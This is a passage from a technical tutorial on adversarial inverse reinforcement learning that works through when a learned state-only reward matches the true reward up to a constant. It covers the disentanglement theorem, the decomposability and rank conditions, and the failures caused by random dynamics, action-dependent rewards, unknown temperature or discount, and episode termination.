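Suppose the library changes the help link on the home page so that it opens the renewal form directly. Under the true reward, the help link now has a Q-value of −1 and the account link still has −1.9, so a soft-optimal user would click on the help link 71% of the time. A learner trained on f still uses −1.178 for the help link and −0.368 for the account link, so it clicks on the help link 31% of the time. The leftover amount is 0.9 × (−1.9 − 0) = −1.71, which is the penalty for a long route that no longer exists. This penalty changes the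 help link's lead of 0.9 to a deficit of 0.81.

Rawat and Rust describe the same problem in economics, where economists often infer preferences to predict how people would respond to a new tax or price. Two rewards can explain past choices equally well and still give different predictions once the transition probabilities change. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) lists two reasons why rewards from adversarial imitation are hard to reuse. They depend on these dynamics and on the policy that was training alongside them.

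### An example with three states

Fu and colleagues built a small example in which the change does as much damage as possible. An agent starts in state S, where action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B. The only action in A or B leads back to S. Returning from A gives a reward of +1, returning from B gives −1, and there is no discounting. The best policy always takes action a and receives +1 per round trip forever.

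We can move each reward one step earlier, from the return step to the outgoing action, by potential shaping with Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −1. For example, the reward for action a becomes 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the reward for the return from A becomes 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

| State and action | True reward | Moved reward | Leads to | Leads to, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, action a | 0 | +1 | A | B |
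| S, action b | 0 | −1 | B | A |
| A, return | +1 | 0 | S | S |
| B, return | −1 | 0 | S | S |

Before the swap, both rewards give +1 for each round trip through A and −1 for each round trip through B, so nobody could tell them apart by watching an agent that maximises one of them.

If the destinations are then swapped, so that action a leads to B and action b leads to A, the agent should switch to action b under the true reward. But an agent trained on the moved reward keeps taking action a, because the moved reward still gives +1 for it. The agent therefore visits B on every trip and receives a true reward of −1 each time.

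Fu and colleagues' agent always takes the best action, but a soft-optimal expert leads to the same failure. With γ = 0.9, this expert takes action a 86% of the time. The simplest version of AIRL would learn an f of −0.153 for action a, −1.953 for action b and 0 for both return steps. After the swap, a policy trained on f would still take action a 86% of the time. Its average undiscounted true reward per round trip would be −0.72, compared with +0.72 for the expert before the swap.

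### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues call the advantage a heavily "entangled" reward because it mixes what the expert wants with how the training environment works. They call a learned reward r' *disentangled* with respect to a true reward r and a set of dynamics if r' and r have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set.

Whether a reward is disentangled depends on the set of dynamics. On the library site, f is disentangled if the set contains only the original site, but not if it also contains the redesigned one. The definition also has no degrees, so a reward that leads to a slightly worse policy under one of the dynamics fails it, just as the moved reward does in the three-state example. Fu and colleagues mention that the definition could allow for some suboptimality, but leave this to future work.

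Fu and colleagues state a theorem for the most demanding set, which contains all possible dynamics: if the true reward depends only on the state, then a disentangled reward must too. Their proof uses the three-state example, which shows that one particular action-dependent reward fails. A short argument covers all rewards r'(s,a). The set includes an environment where all the actions in a state lead to the same next state. Under the true reward, no action there is better than another, so the soft-optimal policy takes them all equally often. Under r', the actions also have the same future, so the policy takes them equally often only if r'(s,a) is the same for all of them. A reward that favours any action in any state therefore fails in this environment.

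The theorem, as Fu and colleagues state it, also excludes rewards that depend on the next state, which is too broad. Gleave and Toyer show that r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) has the same soft-optimal policy as r(s) under all dynamics, although it depends on s'. Correcting this error doesn't help the simplest version of AIRL, because its f depends on the action and not on the next state.

The theorem motivates the full version of AIRL, which uses a state-only reward term and a separate shaping term. In Fu and colleagues' transfer experiments, rewards that could depend on the action did badly.

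The drawback of this restriction is that a state-only reward can't represent the effort an action takes. Suppose the library's home page has two links to the account page, a large button and a small text link, and the user clicks the button 90% of the time. Both lead to the same page, so the preference must come from the clicks themselves. For a soft-optimal user, the button is better by log 9, or about 2.2. A state-only reward gives both clicks the same reward, so it predicts that the user picks each half the time. An f(s,a) can record the difference, but when two links lead to different pages, it can't separate the effort of clicking from the value of the destination.

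The theorem doesn't help here because it assumes that the true reward depends only on the state. If the user finds one click harder than another, the true reward depends on the action, so any state-only reward is wrong.

Rawat and Rust say that economic problems rarely meet this assumption. In one of their examples, a reader of serialised fiction finishes an episode and weighs the cost of the next one against the expected pleasure of continuing. Paying and stopping are two actions in the same state, so a state-only reward would have to give them the same immediate payoff. *Identification Boundary*, a documentation page for the software package econirl, adds market entry, product choice and capital investment as examples. On econirl's own test problem with action-dependent rewards, AIRL failed all eight numerical checks. The distance between its policy and the correct one was 0.40, on a scale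 from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The documentation advises users with such problems to switch methods, because longer training cannot make a state-only reward fit them.

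## When does the learned reward equal the true reward up to a constant?

The full version of AIRL replaces the unrestricted f(s,a) with a function made of two parts:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The *reward term* g and the *shaping term* h each give one number for each state. AIRL keeps g after training as the learned reward, while h enters f in exactly the form of potential shaping. Training the classifier fits both g and h, and the rest of the training loop stays the same. In their robot experiments, Fu and colleagues used a linear function for g and a small neural network for h.

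At the optimum of training, f must still equal the expert's advantage, log π_E(a|s). A function of the state alone would give every action in a state the same value, so it could fit only an expert who picks all actions equally often. Gleave and Toyer point out that f needs the action or the next state as an input even when the true reward needs neither. In the full version of AIRL, the action affects f only through the next state, s'. This is enough if transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, because two actions that lead from the same state to the same next state then have the same advantage.

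The advantage combines the reward of the current state with the change in long-run value that the action brings. Since g(s) is the same for every action the expert could take in a state, it can't represent the consequences of those actions. Only γh(s') differs between them, so training has to capture the consequences in h. Once h accounts for them correctly, g only has to represent the reward of the current state. This is why the learned reward is meant to approximate the true one, even though training never uses the true reward.

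### Two states, worked in full

Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, and the same two actions in each state, "go to A" and "go to B". The reward is 1 for a step that starts in A and 0 for a step that starts in B. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expert is soft-optimal at temperature 1.

The expert has the same options in both states, so the values of A and B differ only by the reward, and V(A) − V(B) = 1. The values are 13.412 for A and 12.412 for B. After discounting, going to A is better than going to B by 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, whichever state the expert is in. A soft-optimal expert goes to A with probability e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + 1) = 0.711.

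AIRL receives only the moves. If training reaches its ideal end, f is log 0.711 = −0.341 for a move to A and log 0.289 = −1.241 for a move to B, as in the earlier training round with the same probabilities. Writing f in terms of g and h gives four equations:

| Move | Equation |
|---|---|
| A to A | g(A) + 0.9h(A) − h(A) = −0.341 |
| A to B | g(A) + 0.9h(B) − h(A) = −1.241 |
| B to A | g(B) + 0.9h(A) − h(B) = −0.341 |
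| B to B | g(B) + 0.9h(B) − h(B) = −1.241 |

The first two moves start in the same state, so subtracting the second equation from the first removes g(A) and −h(A). This leaves 0.9 × (h(A) − h(B)) = 0.9, so h(A) − h(B) = 1.

The first and third moves end in the same state, so subtracting the third equation from the first removes 0.9h(A) and leaves (g(A) − g(B)) − (h(A) − h(B)) = 0. So g(A) − g(B) is also 1. Both differences are correct, because state A's reward and value are each 1 higher than B's.

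The fourth equation follows from the other three, so we can choose one value freely. If we set h(B) to 0, then h(A) is 1, g(A) is −0.241 and g(B) is −1.241. If we set h(B) to 12.412, then g(A) is 1 and g(B) is 0. The expert's behaviour fits both solutions equally well. Adding any amount to h in both states adds a tenth of that amount to g in both states.

If g could depend on the action, h = 0 and g = f would satisfy all four equations, and AIRL would again learn the advantage.

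The reward g also still works when the environment changes. If we swap the destinations, so that "go to A" now leads to B, a soft-optimal learner trained on g takes the action that now leads to A with probability 71.1%, as the expert would. The advantage would fail this test, as it did in the three-state example.

### The same example with 100 recorded moves

Real traces give only an estimate of the expert's probabilities. In 100 moves, this expert goes to A 71 times on average, with a standard deviation of 4.5. Suppose it goes there 65 times. The best f that AIRL could then learn has a difference of log(65/35) = 0.619 between the two moves. Dividing by 0.9 gives h(A) − h(B) = 0.69, and g(A) − g(B) is also 0.69 instead of 1. With 77 moves to A, the learned difference would be 1.34. The typical error is about 0.25 with 100 moves and about 0.025 with 10,000.

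The division by γ makes the discount factor important. A state-only reward affects the choice between actions only through the states they lead to. An expert with γ = 0 ignores those states and picks both actions equally often whatever the rewards are, so its traces contain no information about the rewards. With γ = 0.1, the expert goes to A 52.5% of the time, and the typical error from 100 moves is about 2, twice the difference we are trying to measure.

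We can also use the traces to check the assumption that the true reward depends only on the state. In the equations above, the difference in f between "go to A" and "go to B" is the same in both states. If the expert went to A 80% of the time from A but 60% of the time from B, and the gap persisted with more data, no g(s) and h(s) could reproduce its behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a general test by checking whether a set of linear equations in the state values has a solution. In the earlier case of 16 states and 4 actions, 16 state values would have to account for the policy's 48 independent probabilities, so most policies fit no state-only reward.

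### The theorem and its proof

The guarantee that Fu and colleagues prove needs all of the following assumptions, some of which Kang and Gleave and Toyer state more fully than the original:

- The true reward r(s) depends only on the current state.
- The dynamics are deterministic, so each action in a state always leads to the same next state.
- The dynamics satisfy the *decomposability condition*, which means that all states are linked through chains of states that share a possible predecessor. Every state must also occur both as the start and as the end of some step.
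- The expert is soft-optimal at temperature 1, with a discount factor γ above 0 that AIRL also uses in f.
- Both g and h depend only on the state, and training reaches its ideal end, where the policy matches the expert and D is one half on every possible step.

Then there is a single number c such that, for every state,

g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c

h(s) = V(s) + c

where V is the expert's soft value function under the true reward. The proof below follows Kang's version, which also shows how the two constants are related.

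At the ideal end of training, f equals the advantage for every possible step:

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Because the reward depends only on the state and the next state is certain, Q(s,a) is r(s) + γV(s'). Substituting this gives

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s)

The two sides have the same form, and it is tempting to conclude at once that g is r and h is V. But two sums can be equal when their terms are not. So let δ(s) = g(s) − r(s) be the error in the reward and Δ(s) = h(s) − V(s) the error in the value. Subtracting the right side from the left gives δ(s) + γΔ(s') − Δ(s) = 0, or

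γΔ(s') = Δ(s) − δ(s)

The right side depends only on s, so it is the same whether an action in s leads to state x or to state y. This means γΔ(x) = γΔ(y), and since γ isn't zero, Δ(x) = Δ(y). Any two states that share a predecessor therefore have the same error in their value.

If y also shares a predecessor with a third state z, then Δ(y) = Δ(z), so Δ(x) = Δ(z) too. By assumption, chains of shared predecessors connect all the states, so Δ is the same number c everywhere, and therefore h(s) = V(s) + c.

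Putting c back into the equation gives γc = c − δ(s), so δ(s) = (1 − γ)c and therefore g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c for every state.

In the two-state example, the solution with h(B) = 0 has c = −12.412, so (1 − γ)c = −1.241, which equals g minus the true reward in both states.

The leftover constant doesn't affect which policy is best unless the policy can change how long an episode lasts. So g has the same optimal policy as r in every environment where the policy can't change episode length, which makes g a disentangled reward. The conditions on the dynamics apply only to the environment where AIRL is trained, so g can be used in a new environment with any dynamics, including random ones.

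The constant matters when comparing the learned reward values with the true ones. econirl's documentation page *AIRL* warns that the raw reward parameters are not comparable with those that generated the data. The econirl implementation also adds a small penalty on the size of g and h during training, to stop them drifting in directions that leave behaviour unchanged.

### Which environments link all their states?

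An environment can fail the decomposability condition even if the agent can travel from any state to any other. Gleave and Toyer show this with a two-state cycle, in which A leads only to B and B leads only to A. The agent can reach both states, but they have no shared predecessor, so they are not linked. The expert also has no choice to make, so every reward explains its behaviour equally well.

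Their other example is a grid on which every action moves the agent to a neighbouring cell (left, right, up or down). If we colour the grid like a checkerboard, every step takes the agent to a cell of the other colour. Cells of the same colour are therefore linked to each other, but never to cells of the other colour. The proof then gives one value of c for the white cells and one for the black cells, and the two need not be equal.

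As Cao and colleagues describe, this lets us add any amount to the reward of one group of states if we subtract that amount divided by γ from the reward of the other. With γ = 0.9, for example, we could add 9 to every white cell and subtract 10 from every black cell. An agent that collects 9 on a white cell always loses 10 on the next step, and discounting makes that loss worth exactly 9. No route gives the agent the bonuses without the losses, so the expert behaves the same way under both rewards.

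AIRL could therefore learn a g that gives much more reward to white cells. If the agent could later move diagonally, which keeps it on the same colour, a policy trained on this g would stay on white cells to collect 9 at every step and ignore a true goal worth 1 on a black cell.

Adding a "stay" action fixes both examples. In the two-state cycle, A can then lead to A or B, so the two states share a predecessor. This is the two-state environment worked through above, where "go to A" is the stay action for an agent already in A. On the grid, a white cell can then lead to itself and to its black neighbours, which links the two colours. An expert that preferred white cells would also show it by staying on them.

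The repair is needed in only one cell. In many grid environments, an agent that moves into a wall stays where it is. One cell where this happens links a white cell with a black one, and the chains within each colour connect the remaining cells. Whether a grid meets the condition can therefore depend on what happens at its edges.

The library website fails the condition. The account and help pages are linked because the home page leads to both, but only the account page leads to the renewal form, and no page leads to the home page. This explains why two very different state-only rewards predicted the same clicks earlier. One gave the help page −2.54, and the other gave the account page about +14.4. Adding a refresh button to the home and account pages would link all four pages, because the home page could then lead to itself, the account page or the help page, and the account page could lead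 to itself or the form.

The form's own reward would still be unknown unless the traces include a step that leaves the form, because the reward term in f appears only for the state where a step starts. Kang makes the corresponding point that h is undetermined for a state that never follows another one, because h appears on its own as the value of the state where a step ends.

Cao and colleagues prove that, under deterministic dynamics, the expert's policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. They also criticise Fu and colleagues' wording of the link condition, which requires only that two states can both be reached in one step from some state, and doesn't mention actions. If there is only one action and it leads to a random state, every pair of states shares a predecessor, but the expert never makes a choice, so its behaviour reveals nothing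 about the reward. Cao and colleagues' definition therefore specifies an action for each destination, and their result for random dynamics requires each state to have at least as many sufficiently different actions as possible next states.

### Do the standard benchmarks meet the condition?

Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments satisfy decomposability, but don't show it. Gleave and Toyer report that they could not determine whether the condition holds in the usual tests of reinforcement learning, such as Atari video games and simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo. Kang says that deterministic systems with little branching "routinely fail" the condition.

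Two 2024 papers try to avoid the problem by replacing the condition. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) take the matrix P of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy and subtract 1 from each diagonal entry. They require the result to have rank (the number of linearly independent rows) one less than the number of states. They concede that nobody can test this in practice because the dynamics are unknown, but they expect real environments to be irregular enough to satisfy it.

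Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, support this expectation with random matrix theory. They prove that if P is filled with random probabilities, the rank condition almost certainly holds when the number of states is large. Their simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree with the proof. They attribute poor transfer to the reinforcement learning algorithm used inside AIRL rather than to AIRL itself.

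I'd put no weight on that conclusion, because the rank condition does not guarantee recovery.

The two-state cycle meets the rank condition, yet every reward fits the expert's behaviour. Its transition matrix P has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and subtracting 1 from each diagonal entry gives (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The second row is the negative of the first, so the rank is 1, as required for two states.

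The argument for the rank condition has two flaws. First, it averages the equation for the reward error over the expert's actions, which discards the fact that the equation holds for each action separately. The proof above uses that fact to show that linked states have the same error. Second, the argument solves the averaged equation with the reward error set to zero, which assumes the result it is supposed to prove.

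Zhang, Liu and colleagues also give an example in the other direction, with three states that are all linked but fail the rank condition. The middle state leads to each of the three states a third of the time, and the agent never leaves an outer state. They say that AIRL cannot recover the reward here, but it can if the middle state has a separate action for each destination. The expert's equal choices then show that all three states have the same value. If each outer state has only one action, the outer states must have equal rewards, and the middle state's reward must be lower by log 3, or about 1.10. Recovery fails if the middle state has too few actions, for example if a single random action produces all three outcomes. Cao and colleagues had already excluded such cases by requiring that each state have as many different actions as it has possible next states.

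The random matrices are also a poor model of a robot or a maze, where the agent can only move to nearby states in one step. When every entry of P is random, the agent can move from any state to almost any other in one step, so nearly all states share predecessors from the start.

A cart moving along a line shows why robots are a difficult case. Its state is its position x and speed v. Each action sets the next speed v', and the next position is x' = x + v'. Every state that can follow (x, v) therefore satisfies x' − v' = x, so two states are linked only if the cart came from the same position, and the decomposability condition fails. Adding a stay action doesn't help, because a moving cart changes its position and so can't remain in the same state.

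As a result, the expert's behaviour cannot distinguish a reward of v, for moving fast, from a reward of (1 − γ)x, for being far along the line. The difference between them is potential shaping with the cart's previous position, x − v, as the potential:

γx − (x − v) = v − (1 − γ)x

Both rewards depend only on the state, so AIRL could learn either. They also lead to the same policy wherever speed changes position in the usual way, even if the cart becomes heavier or loses a wheel. On a treadmill, where the position never changes, only the first reward would give the cart a reason to run.

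MuJoCo robots also have states made up of positions and speeds, but the simulator usually runs several small physics steps for each action. These steps may link states that the cart's simpler rules leave unlinked, so the cart example doesn't show whether the MuJoCo benchmarks meet the condition.

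## What breaks the guarantee?

The proof that g equals the true reward up to a constant assumes that transitions are deterministic. Each action then leads to a single next state, so its equation contains only that state's value. If transitions are random, the equation contains an average of the values of several possible next states, and those values can change without changing the average.

### Actions with random outcomes

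Suppose an environment has three states and two actions, and each action has the same probabilities wherever the agent is:

| | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Action 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

All the states are linked, because every state can follow every other. Let the reward be 1 in state 1, 0 in state 2 and an unknown x in state 3, with γ = 0.9. The agent has the same options everywhere, so the values of the states differ only by their rewards, and V(1) − V(2) = 1. The Q-value of action 1 is then higher than that of action 2 by

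0.9 × (0.5 − 0.3) × (V(1) − V(2)) = 0.18.

V(3) cancels because both actions lead to state 3 a fifth of the time. A soft-optimal expert therefore takes action 1 with probability e^0.18 / (e^0.18 + 1) = 0.545, whether x is 1,000 or −1,000. If someone later adds an action that leads straight to state 3, no amount of behaviour recorded in the old environment would let us predict whether the expert would take it.

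Fu and colleagues state a theorem that seems to rule this out. Under the theorem, if a state-only reward reproduces the expert's behaviour in an environment where all states are linked, it equals the true reward up to a constant, and the dynamics need not be deterministic. In the proof, they write the difference between the two rewards as γE[φ(s')] − φ(s), for some function φ of the state, and conclude that φ is the same for all states that can follow s. That step is valid when each action has one outcome, but not in the example. If φ is 0, 0 and 1 for the three states, its average is 0.2 after either action, even though its value differs among the states that follow. Fu and colleagues do limit their separate claim about g and h to deterministic environments.

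Even the part of the reward that the expert's behaviour reveals is harder to estimate here. A reward difference of 1 between states 1 and 2 changes the log-odds of the expert's choice by only 0.18, compared with 0.9 in the earlier two-state environment. With 100 recorded moves, the typical error in the estimated difference is about 1.1, which is larger than the true difference of 1.

### What the classifier learns from random outcomes

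AIRL has another problem in this environment that more data would not solve. For D to be one half on every step, f must equal log π_E(a|s), which is −0.607 for action 1 and −0.787 for action 2. But the full version of f is g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), which depends on the action only through the next state. Both actions can lead to state 1, and f then has the same value for both, so it cannot equal both log probabilities.

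If the policy already matches the expert, logistic regression sets f for each next state close to the average of the two actions' log-probabilities, weighted by how often each action led to that state. Action 1 accounts for 67% of the moves to state 1 and 42% of the moves to state 2, so f is about −0.667 for state 1 and −0.712 for state 2. Dividing the difference by 0.9 gives h(1) − h(2) = 0.05. Since f does not depend on where the step starts, g(1) − g(2) is also 0.05, a twentieth of the true difference.

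A policy trained on this reward would take action 1 only 50.2% of the time, so it would move away from the expert. f would then include the visit ratio between expert and policy, which would raise the learned reward difference slightly. The two models would settle at a reward difference of about 0.09, with the policy taking action 1 in 50.4% of cases.

Fu and colleagues describe f in random environments as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. Computing the advantage requires averaging h over the possible outcomes of one action, but the classifier averages over the actions that could have produced one outcome. A learner that knew the transition probabilities could fix this by replacing h(s') in f with its average over the possible next states for the action taken.

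### The exact condition

That repair would still leave x unknown. Cao and colleagues prove exactly when a state-only reward can be recovered from the expert's policy, and the result follows from the same equation as before. Let δ(s) again be the error in the reward and Δ(s) the error in the value. With random outcomes, the equation becomes

γE[Δ(s') | s, a] = Δ(s) − δ(s).

The right side is the same for every action in s, so the expected value of Δ in the next state must be as well. Conversely, any Δ with this property in every state gives another reward that fits the expert's behaviour, with the error δ(s) = Δ(s) − γE[Δ(s')|s]. So the expert's policy determines the reward up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only ones with this property.

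A Δ that varies across states can't produce a constant δ, because δ is at least (1 − γ) times the highest value of Δ in the state where Δ is highest, and at most (1 − γ) times the lowest value in the state where Δ is lowest.

In the three-state example, a Δ of 0, 0 and 1 has the property. It gives reward errors of −0.18, −0.18 and 0.82, which raise state 3's reward by 1 relative to the others. Any multiple of this Δ also has the property.

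The condition doesn't always require as many actions as there are possible next states. Suppose we change only action 2 in state 3, so that it leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The choices in states 1 and 2 still force Δ(1) = Δ(2), and the choice in state 3 now forces Δ(1) = Δ(3). These equalities determine all three rewards up to a shared constant, even though each state has only two actions.

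Barely meeting the condition is of little use in practice. If action 2 in state 3 led to the three states with probabilities 0.3, 0.49 and 0.21, the condition would hold, but the choice of action would change the chance of reaching state 3 by only one percentage point. Estimating x would then require dividing the sampling error by 0.009. With 100 recorded moves from state 3, the typical error in x would be at least 22, and with a million it would still be at least 0.2. Cao and colleagues likewise note that the stability of the answer depends on how well conditioned the system of equations is.

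### The rank condition on the same example

In symbols, the rank condition in the random-matrix paper by Zhang and colleagues is rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. In the three-state example, every row of P is (0.409, 0.391, 0.2), so P − I is

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | −0.591 | 0.391 | 0.2 |
| State 2 | 0.409 | −0.609 | 0.2 |
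| State 3 | 0.409 | 0.391 | −0.8 |

The first two rows are independent and the third is a combination of them, so the rank is 2, as required. AIRL should therefore recover the reward of state 3, but no method can.

This is the effect of averaging over the expert's actions. Before averaging, each state has two equations, and together they force Δ(1) = Δ(2). After averaging, each state has one:

0.9 × (0.409Δ(1) + 0.391Δ(2) + 0.2Δ(3)) = Δ(s) − δ(s)

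We can now pick any three values of Δ and solve for δ, so the averaged equations don't rule out any reward. They allow a reward that favours state 2 over state 1, although the expert's behaviour shows the opposite. As stated, the theorem requires γP − I to have rank |S| − 1, but this matrix has full rank |S| for any γ below 1. Zhang and colleagues get their condition by letting γ approach 1.

The random-matrix argument concerns the singular values of P − I, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Each singular value of zero lowers the rank by one. The proof shows that if each row of P is drawn uniformly from all possible probability distributions, then with high probability one singular value is 0 and the others lie within |S|^(−1/4) of 1, a margin of 0.18 for 900 states and 0.14 for 2,500. This happens because a typical entry of P is only about 1/|S|,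 so P shrinks a vector whose entries average zero almost to zero, and P − I acts on it almost like −I. The proof also allows for obstacles around a few states. In the simulated maze, the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers became wider.

The result about P is correct, but P doesn't show how many actions the agent had. The agent with a single random action almost certainly meets the rank condition too, even though its behaviour reveals nothing about the reward.

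A similar argument does work for the exact condition if there are at least two actions. When we draw the outcomes of both actions at random, constant functions are almost certainly the only ones with equal averages under both actions. But for other functions, the averages differ very little. With 900 states whose values have a standard deviation of 1, the discounted values of two random actions typically differ by about 0.04, so the expert chooses the better one only 51% of the time. We could therefore identify the reward in principle, but we would need a huge number of traces.

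### Rewards and habits that depend on the action

The remaining assumptions can fail even when every outcome is certain. Take the earlier two-state environment and call the actions button 1, which leads to A, and button 2, which leads to B. Three experts could use these buttons for different reasons:

- The first receives a reward of 1 for each step that starts in A.
- The second doesn't care about the state but finds button 2 harder to press, at a cost of 0.9.
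- The third cares about neither and has a habit of pressing button 1 71.1% of the time.

All three experts press button 1 with probability 0.711 in each state. Using the full version of AIRL, we would conclude in each case that A is worth 1 more than B, which is right only for the first expert. Testing whether a state-only reward can fit the behaviour doesn't reveal this error, because such a reward fits perfectly.

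The third expert violates the entropy bonus's assumption that all actions are equally likely by default. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, by Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), covers agents that are penalized for departing from some other default policy, π₀. It proves that changing the default has the same effect as adding a reward for each action, proportional to the logarithm of the action's new default probability divided by its old one. A habit of choosing button 1 with probability 0.711 is therefore equivalent to a reward of log(0.711/0.5) = 0.352 for button 1 and log(0.289/0.5) = −0.548 for button 2. The difference is 0.9, which equals the second expert's effort penalty.

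In other environments, an action-dependent reward leads to behaviour that no state-only reward can fit. For such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the state values that give the best least-squares solution to the equations. The resulting reward depends on the action as little as the expert's behaviour allows, but it is not guaranteed to be the true reward.

### An unknown temperature or discount factor

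AIRL assumes that the expert's temperature λ, the weight of the entropy bonus, is 1. A higher λ makes the expert's choices more random. An expert that maximises r + λH, where H is the entropy, makes the same choices as one that maximises r/λ + H, because dividing the objective by λ doesn't change which policy is best. AIRL therefore learns r/λ plus a constant. If the first expert had a temperature of 2, it would press button 1 only 61.1% of the time, and the learned reward difference between A and B would be 0.5 instead of 1.

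The wrong scale is harmless for a learner that only maximises the learned reward, but it matters when we combine that reward with another one. Suppose an engineer adds a penalty of 0.7 for each step in A. A would still be better than B by 0.3 under the true reward, but worse by 0.2 under the learned reward. If the temperature varied from state to state, as it might for a person who takes more care with some decisions than others, no single rescaling could correct the learned reward.

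A wrong discount factor does more damage. Suppose the expert uses γ_E while AIRL uses γ. With deterministic dynamics and linked states, the argument from the original proof gives h(s) = (γ_E/γ)V(s) plus a constant, and then

g(s) = r(s) + (γ_E/γ − 1)V(s) + constant.

The learned reward now includes a multiple of the value function, which the shaping term was supposed to prevent. With γ_E = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the value function is multiplied by −0.091. For example, if the expert can stay at a goal and collect a reward of 1 at every step, then, ignoring the entropy bonus, the goal has a value of 10, a state one step away has a value of 9, and a very distant state has a value near 0. Apart from the constant, AIRL would learn a reward of 0.09 for the goal, −0.82 for the state next to it, and about 0 for the distant state.

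In the original environment, this reward still leads a learner with γ = 0.99 to behave like the expert, because the penalty for approaching the goal is small compared with the long-run benefit of staying there. But if a new wall separated the neighbouring state from the goal, the learner would avoid that state, even though it would have no reason to under the true reward.

### States the expert never visits

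In theory, a soft-optimal expert takes every action with some probability, so a long enough record covers every state the expert can reach. But the probability can be tiny. If B's reward were 8 lower than A's in the two-state environment, the expert would go to B about once in 1,340 moves, and a record of 100 moves would probably contain no visits to B.

A record of 100 moves without a visit to B still gives us a lower bound on the reward difference between A and B. If the expert went to B on 3% of its moves or more, such a record would occur less than 5% of the time, so we can conclude with 95% confidence that B's reward is at least 3.9 lower than A's. We can't tell how much lower, because differences of 10 and 1,000 would almost certainly produce identical records. The size of the difference matters if the expert avoids two states and a later change forces the learner to choose between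 them.

While the policy still tries B, AIRL treats moves to B like the actions that a deterministic expert never takes, so the size of the learned penalty depends on when training stops. Once the policy also avoids B, the classifier gets no new data about B, and B's learned reward changes only as a side effect of fitting other states with the same network.

A state can also appear in every trace and still reveal nothing about its reward. Cao and colleagues point out that this happens if the agent starts in a state and can never return to it. For example, every visit begins on the library's home page and no page links back to it, so no click can depend on whether the user likes it. Its reward would start to affect clicks if the library added a "home" link.

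Gleave and Toyer mention that asking people to compare outcomes can avoid this kind of ambiguity, because the questions can cover states that the demonstrations don't, but answering them takes more mental effort.

### When the constant matters

Cao and colleagues treat the leftover constant as harmless. This is correct in the settings they analyse, where the process either continues forever or stops after a fixed number of steps. But when the agent can decide to stop, the constant can reverse the agent's behaviour.

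Suppose a task has one state with two actions, "continue" and "finish", and each step gives a reward of −1. With γ = 0.9, continuing forever has a return of −10, while finishing at once has a return of −1. A soft-optimal agent finishes with probability 61% at each step. If we add 2 to the reward, each step gives +1, so continuing forever returns 10 and finishing at once returns 1. The agent then finishes with a probability of about 1 in 8,100 at each step.

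In AIRL, if h is too high by the same amount c in every state, the learned reward exceeds the true one by (1 − γ)c. For example, with γ = 0.9, an h that is 20 too high adds 2 to every reward. This error could easily go unnoticed because the classifier fits the traces equally well with any c, as long as no episode ends early.

Traces in which the expert chooses to finish can determine the constant c, if AIRL handles the last step correctly. Nothing follows the last step, so its true advantage is r(s) − V(s). If we fix h at 0 for the end of the episode, f on the last step is g(s) − h(s), which equals r(s) − V(s) − γc. The two match only if c is 0. If the network instead learns h for the end, c remains arbitrary. Training on fixed-length episodes avoids other problems but removes this evidence, so it would be risky to reuse the resulting reward in a task that the agent can end.

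### A second environment

Several of these ambiguities disappear if we can watch the same expert under different conditions. The table shows how often each of the three button-pressing experts would press button 1 after a change:

| Expert | Original | Destinations swapped | γ = 0.5 | Last step before a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers state A | 71.1% | 28.9% | 62.2% | 50% |
| Finds button 2 harder | 71.1% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
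| Has a habit | 71.1% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 71.1% |

Any one of the three changes distinguishes the expert who prefers A from the other two. Nothing in the table distinguishes effort from habit, because they are mathematically equivalent.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that may depend on both the state and the action. If a second reward explains the expert's behaviour in two environments, it must differ from the true reward by potential shaping in each. For each state and action, the potentials w in the first environment and w̃ in the second must change the reward by the same amount, averaged over the possible next states. If this is possible only when at least one potential is constant, the two environments together determine the reward up to a constant. The environments can differ in their dynamics or only in the expert's discount factor. The result requires a known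 temperature.

The swapped buttons pass this test. Let d be w(A) − w(B), and let d̃ be the same difference for w̃. Comparing the two buttons gives d = −d̃, because the destinations are reversed, and comparing the two states gives d = d̃, so both differences are zero. If the dynamics stay the same and the discount factor changes from 0.9 to 0.5, the equations are 0.9d = 0.5d̃ and d = d̃, and both differences are again zero.

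A second environment doesn't always help. In the three-state random example, changing the discount factor would leave x unknown, because neither action would affect how often state 3 occurs. To learn x, we would need an environment in which at least one action does.

A deadline can replace the second environment because the expert has fewer future steps to consider as the deadline approaches. On the last step, only the immediate reward matters, so any remaining preference between the buttons must come from a difference in their immediate rewards. Building on a 2021 result by Kim and others, Cao and colleagues prove that one deterministic environment can be enough if the number of steps is fixed and the reward doesn't change over time. For example, it is enough if the starting state can lead to itself, every state is at most k steps away from it, and the expert makes at least k + 1 decisions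 before the deadline. In the button example, two decisions are enough.

Standard AIRL can't use this evidence because f has no input for the time remaining. To learn from two environments, it would need a shared g, which may depend on the action, and a separate h for each environment.

### How quickly does the error shrink?

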